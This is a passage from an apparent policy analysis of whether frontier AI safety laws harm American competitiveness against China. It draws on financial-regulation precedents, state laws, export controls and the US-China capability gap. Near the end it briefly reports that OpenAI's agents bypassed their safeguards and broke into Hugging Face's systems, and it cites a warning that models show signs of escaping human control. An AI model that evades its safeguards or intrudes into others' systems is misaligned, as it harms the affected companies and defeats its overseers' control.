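| Sondershaus | Banks under many regulatory regimes had higher default risk and received state aid more often | That the mixture of regimes was the cause |
| Simmons and Elkins | Governments' controls on money and currency responded to economic competition | That bank supervisors behave the same way |
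| Rosen | American banks that switched supervisors earned more without becoming riskier | How switching worked during the mortgage boom |
| Agarwal and colleagues | State examiners were more lenient than federal ones towards the same banks | That states were lenient in order to attract banks |
| Dell'Ariccia and Marquez | In theory, a common standard helps most when countries are similar and their banks compete closely | How far real regulators loosened |
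| Cañón Salazar and colleagues | In theory, loosening spreads when the more cautious regulator becomes keener on growth | What happens when a failure's costs fall on other countries |

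## The international-race argument against frontier AI safety rules

There is no comparable run of data for frontier AI, because the first American law aimed at it took effect only in January 2026. The warning that such laws would help China is older. In 2018, when Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg about privacy at Facebook, he said American companies had to be free to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese rivals. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter article, traces the same argument through disputes over privacy law and the break-up of big technology companies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, soon used it against AI rules in general, saying, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

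Company executives and politicians now argue both that safety rules will make developers leave and that China will pull ahead even if they stay.

### Leaving California

In August 2024 California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

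OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. The company predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

OpenAI did not name anyone who was planning to move, and moving engineers or reincorporating in another state would not have helped a developer much. As Wiener replied, SB 1047 covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. A developer that moved its engineers to Texas would still have had to comply. So would one that reincorporated elsewhere, just as a factory in New Jersey must follow that state's rules even if its owner has a Delaware charter. A developer could have avoided the rules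 by withholding its model from California, but it would have given up a market of nearly 40 million people, including many of its best business customers.

OpenAI's better objection was about expertise rather than relocation. The bill dealt partly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the company argued that federal agencies understood these far better than California did and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts. It said it wanted federal rules instead.

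### Falling behind China

By 2025 most opponents of AI rules were talking about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article attacking the race argument, collects many of their statements. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, calling its requirements a threat to American leadership. In Paris the next month, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and described authoritarian governments using AI for military and intelligence work. In May Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the United States should outrace China in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

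According to the international-race argument, the country whose companies build the best frontier model first may gain a military advantage. Such a model can help its users find flaws in software, plan military operations and do further AI research, and the country may be able to extend its advantage if the model helps to build the next one. A domestic safety law slows only the companies that the government can reach. OpenAI (2025) made this point to the White House in March, arguing that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. If the American lead is only a few months, even a modest delay could lose it without making the most dangerous Chinese model any safer.

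A market-access rule does not address this argument, because the Chinese army can use a Chinese model even if its developer is barred from selling it in California.

### What the quotations were about

OpenAI's March 2025 submission lists among China's advantages an "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws. It was describing Chinese companies that stay in China and gain because their American competitors have to follow those laws. This is not regulatory arbitrage in the usual sense, because nobody changes anything to escape a rule. The passage is often misread. Abiri, for example, takes it as a warning that development will move to places with little oversight.

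OpenAI made its clearest remarks about moving in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), where it asked Britain to let developers train on copyrighted work without a licence. It said that companies decide where to train models partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that talent would follow. Relocation is a much more serious possibility in that case because, as OpenAI pointed out, copyright is territorial. A developer that trains a model in Japan follows Japanese copyright law, but a safety law that applies to everyone who offers a model in Britain would still cover that model.

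Some of the other warnings concerned electricity. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but only if the country failed to meet their energy needs. In October, OpenAI (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. That gap of more than eight to one is a larger disadvantage than any safety law proposed in America would create.

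| Speaker and date | Subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Companies will incorporate elsewhere or withhold models |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Engineers and founders will leave California |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Electricity supply | Developers may have to move overseas |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | State AI laws | China will gain on American companies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | British copyright law | Developers will train models elsewhere |
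| Cruz, May 2025 | "European-style" AI rules | China will win the race |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Electricity supply | China will gain on the United States |

### California's two decisions

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but, as DailyAI's *California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 AI safety bill* pointed out, he did not warn that they might leave. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they were risky, CFO Dive reported.

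The first objection, taken literally, is a reason for a broader law. Earlier that month, Newsom had also said he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, so a general concern about innovation probably influenced his decision. There is little evidence that he believed the relocation claim, and none of his stated reasons depend on it.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Wiener based on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *What They Are Saying*. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which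 is 0.2 per cent of that threshold.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability provisions or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Industry opposition, including the competitiveness argument, therefore probably kept California from enacting the stricter bill, but it did not prevent a law altogether. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws too. In a race to the bottom, they would have offered developers an escape from California's rules. Few leading developers are based in either state, so they had less to lose than California, but they also passed up a chance to attract more of them.

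### Trying to stop the states

The argument briefly had more success in Washington. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The vote is poor evidence that most members agreed with them, because the ban was a short passage in a large bill about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there and would have opposed it. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

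An attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every such federal move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state laws. OpenAI had already conceded much of this in a footnote to its March 2025 submission, where it wrote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

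In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of such an act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

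The draft separates two complaints that companies usually make together. One is that fifty states might impose fifty different rules, and the other is that any strict rule will slow American companies down. Google raised the first in 2025, when it asked the White House to prevent a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development, as TechTarget reported. Congress could solve that problem with a single strict national law. Swap dealers in 1998 used a real legal problem in much the same way that companies now use the differences between state rules.

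In August 2024 OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of SB 1047, but seven months later it asked Washington to protect companies from state laws in return for cooperation on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". It cited 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, but most bills never become law, and most of these had little to do with frontier safety. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Scott Wiener's office calls the California, New York and Illinois laws the three strongest state laws on frontier safety.

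Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) treat the patchwork as half of a trade-off in *AI regulation*. If governments write different rules, companies face a fragmented market, but trying to avoid this may make it easier for companies to pick the most convenient rules. They expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though they think conflicting interests may push countries towards isolation instead. They also warn of capture, in which companies get governments to write rules in the companies' interest. A company that wants weak rules has a reason to describe its own interest as the nation's. But capture can also produce strict rules, if a large company can afford to comply with them and its smaller competitors cannot.

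### Europe's postponement

The rivals that worry European Union officials are mostly American. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI built into products such as medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delays are sixteen months and a year, respectively.

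The European Commission proposed the delay as part of a campaign to make European companies more competitive, and also because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The competitiveness argument probably made the delay easier to pass, but the Commission might well have needed a delay anyway.

The postponement matters little for frontier safety because the Omnibus did not delay the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties, which include testing the models for serious risks and reporting incidents, began in August 2025.

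### Washington takes two models off the market

The Trump administration used the race argument against state laws, but in June 2026 it imposed a restriction much harsher than anything in SB 53. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

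Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials who had warned that burdensome rules would make America lose its lead were evidently willing to keep two leading American models off the market for 19 days, so they must have thought at least some risks justified a delay.

The administration's testing framework is not a good model for regulation. A developer can read SB 53 and work out what it requires, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. If companies are right that uncertainty slows them down, they have more reason to complain about this secrecy than about a duty to publish their safety plans.

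### Who has left, and what compliance costs

There is no documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or main research out of California or the European Union because of a frontier safety law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to go. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced offices in Munich since the Act became law, and both still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

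Companies have been more willing to withhold products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the country's privacy regulator objected, then made changes and restored the service. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the Union months later than in Britain and America, and in 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the Union. These disputes were mainly about privacy and uncertainty over European rules in general, but they support Lofgren's warning about unreleased models more than OpenAI's prediction about departing engineers. The Italian case also shows that a regulator can win changes to a product by controlling access to a large market.

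A company can also avoid rules without relocating, by rearranging its business. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examined how companies might follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company could have a person review an AI system's advice and argue that the system no longer acted autonomously, even if the reviewer nearly always accepted the advice. Or it could call a commercial project scientific research, which the Act exempts. The researchers found little documentation of such behaviour so far and relied largely on examples from other industries. But the London swaps subsidiaries escaped American rules by changing one clause in their contracts, so regulators have good reason to watch for similar behaviour.

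Abiri cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering relocating their headquarters. Most of their companies do not build frontier models, and the group that ran the survey was also concerned about a shortage of capital for growing firms. Before the European bonus cap, British bankers said they were even more willing to leave, but most of them stayed.

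Compliance costs are harder to determine. Yew and her colleagues report estimates that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Both figures are forecasts, and they mainly concern high-risk systems built by ordinary companies. For a model that costs $100 million to train, €400,000 would be less than half a per cent. An extra 17 per cent would be $17 million, which a frontier developer would notice, but there is no reason to expect paperwork costs to grow in proportion to the computing bill.

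The leading developers have not published what SB 53 costs them, but it is probably very little, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before it passed. The law is therefore a weak test of the competitiveness argument. No developer left California over a duty to publish documents, but some might still leave if they had to get a licence before training a model.

### How much delay a race can bear

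In a race, the delay a rule causes usually matters more than the money it costs. Suppose an American company releases a new model every six months and a Chinese company matches each one six months later. If the American government checks each model for 30 days before release, the lead at release falls from six months to about five. It doesn't shrink further with later models, because the company can work on its next model during the check.

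Now suppose a different rule slows the research itself by 10 per cent, perhaps by requiring approval for every large experiment. After 60 months, the American company has done 54 months' worth of research and lost its whole lead. Opponents of regulation are right to fear a rule like this, but they often use the same argument against rules that affect only a model's release or that require a company to publish its plans.

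A delay in public release may also do little military harm. If the government gets a model 30 days before the public does, government experts can start using it at once. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead, but whether the company's researchers could keep using them matters more to the race. If they could, the company lost sales but little progress.

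### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri argues that anyone who wants to give up safety rules to win the race has to assume that an early lead will last, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that the lead will bring more security than the rules would have. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

His evidence on the first comes mainly from Stanford's AI Index. On a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which, the best American model's rating was 9.3 per cent above the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent above it in February 2025. These ratings imply that people preferred the American model in roughly 65 of 100 comparisons at first and 53 at the end. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing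 power for AI and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

These figures exaggerate how far China caught up. Leading models were near the maximum score on MMLU, so the gap in scores would have shrunk even if the gap in ability had not. People chatting with a model also rarely give it the long, difficult tasks that would separate the best model from the second best. Still, in late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind, so Abiri was right that a large advantage in money and computing does not produce a lead of many years.

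The implications of a short lead are less clear, because it is worth less but also easier to lose. Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. People who expect AI to automate AI research think it could, because a company that automates research six months early might use the time to extend its lead greatly. If they are right, the small gaps of 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what happens next.

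On the second assumption, Abiri relies mostly on other industries. He reports that British financial companies that completed their regulator's special testing programme got 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The programme may not fully explain this difference, because the regulator chose which companies to admit, and promising companies were more likely to apply and to finish. Drug approval is a better example. The median American review fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. This shows that a well-staffed regulator can work much faster without abandoning its standards, but 9.9 months could still be longer than the American lead in AI.

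He also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy, and only slightly on its digital regulation. Her explanation is a useful reply to Cruz, who offered Europe as a warning, but it does not show how much a strict frontier safety law would hurt competitiveness, because Europe had no such law for most of the period in question.

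The third assumption is the most important, since a country could lose some speed and still be safer. Abiri argues that abilities developed without safeguards soon reach adversaries through leaks, theft, open publication and researchers who change jobs. If an American company gains two months by skipping its security work, and a foreign intelligence service then steals the model, the rival gains far more than two months. A rule requiring that work would have protected the lead. The argument applies well to rules on security and on testing whether a model can help make weapons. It applies less well to a rule that mostly benefits consumers, though such a rule may be worth having for other reasons.

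### A lead as a safety measure

Some people who worry a great deal about AI risk also want the United States to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, while one in a close race could not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee in July 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that an American pause would give power to adversaries. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration over regulation. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who also asked the committee to require testing of powerful new models.

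Critics of the race argument have reached the same conclusion from different claims about the American lead over China. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks argued that the United States could adopt safety rules because it was far ahead. In 2025 Abiri argued that it should adopt them because no lead would last. Both might be right, but the size of the lead evidently does not settle whether to adopt safety rules without a view about what the country should do with its lead.

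A lead over China makes people safer only if someone uses it to take more care. A single American company will find that difficult because its closest competitors are also American. If the United States is six months ahead of China but OpenAI is only one month ahead of Google, OpenAI cannot spend four months on extra testing without falling behind Google. If a rule made every American developer do the extra testing, they would stay in the same order and still be two months ahead of China. On this view, a domestic safety rule lets a country use its lead to take more care, so people who value the lead for safety's sake should want one. They can still object to a particular rule that would waste the extra time.

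In 2026 the sponsors of the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, proposed doing this by agreement. After reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed their safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the sponsors asked the leading developers to slow down together until safety research caught up, with independent checks on compliance. If only American companies joined, they could slow down only while their lead lasted. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation.

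### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) expect the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but think it could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. They connect the $2.5 trillion loss in technology shares in the days after the election with the change in Congress. Even if investors were reacting to the prospect of regulation, they were forecasting profits, and a rule can reduce an American company's profits without helping a Chinese one.

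Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto. He wants to stop the states from regulating AI, and many Democrats will not agree to that without substantial federal rules in return. The Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed such a deal in June, but House Democrats, then in the minority, thought it offered too little in return.

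## How far the financial cases apply to frontier AI

In nearly every financial case, the rule was costly and business could move, but the competitiveness argument usually failed at a later step. A "yes" in the last column of this table counts against the argument.

| Case | 1. Costly rule? | 2. Could firms move or rivals gain? | 3. Enough to matter? | 4. Would the country lose more than the rule saved? | 5. Was there a better response? |
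|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar deposits, 1957–81 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Perhaps: common reserve rules, never agreed |
| Bank capital, 1983–88 | Yes | Yes, Japanese banks | Plausibly | Unclear | Yes: Basel I |
| Swaps, 1998–2000 | Probably, though nobody had proposed one | Yes | Unproven | Doubtful | Yes: make swaps enforceable and still regulate dealers |
| British supervision, 2000–07 | Yes | Yes | Untested | No, judging by 2008 | Yes: more capital and liquidity |
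| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002–07 | Yes | Yes | Mainly for small companies | Doubtful | Yes: cheaper audits |
| Bank conduits, to 2007 | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes | No | Yes: full capital for guarantees, as in Spain |
| Swaps, after 2010 | Yes | Yes | For some euro swaps | Probably not | Partly: rules that followed American banks abroad |

Frontier AI differs from finance at several of these steps. Some of the differences make the argument weaker and others make it stronger.

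### What can move

Frontier AI development is harder to move than a swap, which a bank can rebook in a day. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity for a city. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to get its first 100,000 chips running in an empty factory in Memphis, which was exceptionally fast. Industry estimates in 2025 put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at around $50 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $10 billion, far more than any fine under California's SB 53. The real cost of moving would be lower, because the developer could let someone else use the site and many developers rent their computing anyway, but it would still be far higher than the cost of opening a branch in Nassau.

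The US government can also stop developers who move abroad from taking their hardware with them. OpenAI's data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, needed American export licences for its chips. The Treasury had no comparable power over swap dealers in 1998. The claim that safety laws would drive developers abroad is more believable for new data centres than for existing ones, though cheap power is a more likely reason to build abroad.

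Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but a finished model is easier to move than either. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are a file. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send abroad in under 40 minutes. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights that month so that anyone could run the model on their own computers. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

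In finance, the risk usually stayed at home when business moved abroad. When a bank booked a loan in the Caribbean, for example, its parent still bore the risk. With frontier AI, the risk may spread abroad even if the developer stays in San Francisco, because a stolen copy of its model can do harm anywhere.

### Rules that follow the customer

A market-access rule deals with most of the relocation claim, but it leaves gaps that a rule for resident firms can partly fill.

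| Situation | Market-access rule | Rule for resident firms |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer moves abroad and keeps its American customers | Applies | Does not apply |
| A Chinese developer sells in the United States | Applies | Does not apply |
| An American developer uses a new model only inside the company | Usually does not apply | Applies |
| The Chinese army uses a Chinese model | Does not apply | Does not apply |

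Developers can use their best models internally for AI research before selling them, so a law that applied only at the point of sale would miss that use. SB 53 partly covers it by requiring the largest developers to assess the risks of internal use.

Open weights cause a different problem because a government can fine an American company that builds an unsafe product on a Chinese model, but may have no power over the model's developer. It might then regulate only the companies that adapt models for particular uses.

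### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how that decision could make products less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist, such as a company making medical software, then adapts the system and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

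Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally, and adding x points costs a company $(x²/100) million. Without regulation, each company adds 25 points. The product then scores 50 and earns $50 million, and each company makes $18.75 million after costs.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to score at least 40. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to add all 40 points, at a cost of $16 million. The specialist still makes $4 million, so it stays in business. The developer makes $20 million, more than before, so it stops its safety work and the product's score falls from 50 to 40. Without the rule, the developer could not have made $20 million this way, because the specialist would have added only 25 points and the developer's share would have been $12.5 million.

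Laufer and colleagues prove that in the basic version of this game, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist alone will backfire. A requirement can backfire only if it is below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. In the example, a minimum of 50 or more cannot reduce the safety of a product that reaches the market.

Regulating both companies can leave both better off. If a rule requires the developer to reach 50 points and the final product to reach 100, each company adds 50 points at a cost of $25 million. Revenue doubles to $100 million, and each makes $25 million. Neither would have done this voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets only half the extra revenue. The rule lets each rely on the other, much as a common standard would have helped the two financial centres in the earlier game. This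 may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The model has one developer and one regulator, so it cannot show whether a rival in another country would gain. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, and it leaves out harm to people other than customers. Moonshot would have little reason to respond as the developer in the example does, because it would not share revenue with every American company that downloads its weights. The result is more useful as a warning to governments that want to regulate the uses of AI but not domestic developers.

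### Who would bear the harm

Bank losses fell mainly on shareholders and on taxpayers in the bank's home country, with exceptions such as Depfa. That gave a government some reason to be careful, even if it ignored harm to foreigners. AI harms may fall entirely outside the developer's country. A criminal can use an American model to attack a hospital in Brazil, and an epidemic started with a model's help could spread everywhere.

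Suppose an untested model would cause $10 billion of expected harm around the world, a quarter of it in the United States. A testing rule that prevents all of this harm would cost American companies $4 billion. The rule would save Americans only $2.5 billion, so the fourth step of the competitiveness argument holds for the United States, even though the world would be $6 billion better off with the rule. China would have the same incentive not to adopt such a rule.

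Strict AI rules also protect the country that adopts them less than strict financial rules did. Spain could keep its banks out of the conduit business whatever Germany did, but its AI rules could not stop a cyberattack carried out with a foreign model. This is an argument for an international agreement over acting alone. But as long as the most capable models are American, American rules will be the first to cover new dangers.

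Frontier AI could also cause greater harm than the failure of a financial firm. Governments were able to restore the capital of RBS and AIG, and they eventually recovered most of what they put into RBS and everything they put into AIG. They would have no comparable remedy for an epidemic caused with the help of AI.

### How close China is

If Japanese banks had taken more business from American ones in 1987, the United States would have lost profits, jobs and some tax revenue. Falling behind in AI could also leave the country militarily weaker, so the argument about losing ground to foreign rivals is much stronger for AI than it was for finance.

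The strength of the competitiveness argument depends partly on the size of the American lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Kimi K3 then did better than some American flagship models on general tests, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was much worse than leading US models at exploiting software flaws, a skill with military uses. That finding is uncertain because CAISI based it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that openly published models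 were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

Some of the disagreement comes from how to measure the gap. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 106 in September. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model and four months if measured from the May model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about five and a half months.

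The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure as 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These figures come from different tests, and none shows how long China would need to close the gap.

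Most of the estimates in months fall between four and eight. They compare released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

### Copying and chips

Some of China's progress may come from distilling American models. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

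Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The accusers and the developers have opposing interests in whether Chinese research looks derivative.

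If the US government is right that Chinese companies copy answers from American models, delaying a model's release reduces the American lead less than it seems to. A Chinese company cannot copy answers from a model it cannot use, so a 30-day safety check before release also delays the copying by 30 days. Checking who is buying access to a model could protect the lead as well as public safety.

The United States can also slow its rival directly, which bank regulators could not do in 1987. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington had licensed some sales, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that those chips were still not reaching China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the restrictions again just before the two presidents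 met in November.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators reply that more restrictions will push their companies to become self-sufficient. Both could be right, since controls may slow China now but lead it to develop better chips of its own later.

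The fifth step of the competitiveness argument depends on how dropping a safety rule compares with better security and chip controls as a way to protect the lead. If those measures preserve several months of the lead, and the rule shortens it by a few weeks, dropping the rule is a poor way to protect it.

### What China regulates

Eric Schmidt's claim that China was not stopping things because of regulation was misleading even when he made it. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to follow government rules on content. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and official registration. Under a 2024 technical standard, it should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse.

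This is a market-access rule and is stricter about public release than any American state law, but its main purpose is political control. It exempts research and services that are not open to the mainland public, so it does little to limit what a Chinese developer can build for the army or for its own use.

Chinese companies narrowed the gap while these rules were in force. That is some evidence against the idea that requiring any check before release means losing the race, though nobody knows how fast the companies would have progressed without the rules.

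China may soon go further. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month an essay from the Communist Party journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human control. Although the essay has no legal force, it makes it harder to assume that Beijing would reject every limit.

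### From Basel to Shenzhen

Britain and the United States could press other countries to accept Basel I because large international banks needed access to their markets, and supervisors could calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts. The United States and China are rivals, and neither can make the other's developers comply with safety rules by threatening to shut them out of its market. The nearest American equivalent to that threat is control over chip sales. The United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for a safety agreement, but that would speed up the competitor it is trying to slow.

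Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, they established a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' accounts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said China had agreed to do the same. The Chinese version calls it AI. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would require a call.

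On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance reports that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". The next day, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

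These agreements resemble the Basel Committee's 1975 Concordat, which settled who was responsible for supervising what, more than they resemble Basel I, the agreement on minimum capital that took the committee another 13 years. The committee's members were also allies, and none of them thought that a rival's extra bank capital might be a military deception.

### How each side could check the other

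An agreement on frontier AI would need something inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. The paper makes verification central because the two countries do not trust each other.

Inspectors can estimate the scale of training without seeing the model. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, three times the level at which SB 53 starts to apply. It is harder to find out whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favours an international halt, suggests that AI tools could distinguish the two without revealing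 secrets.

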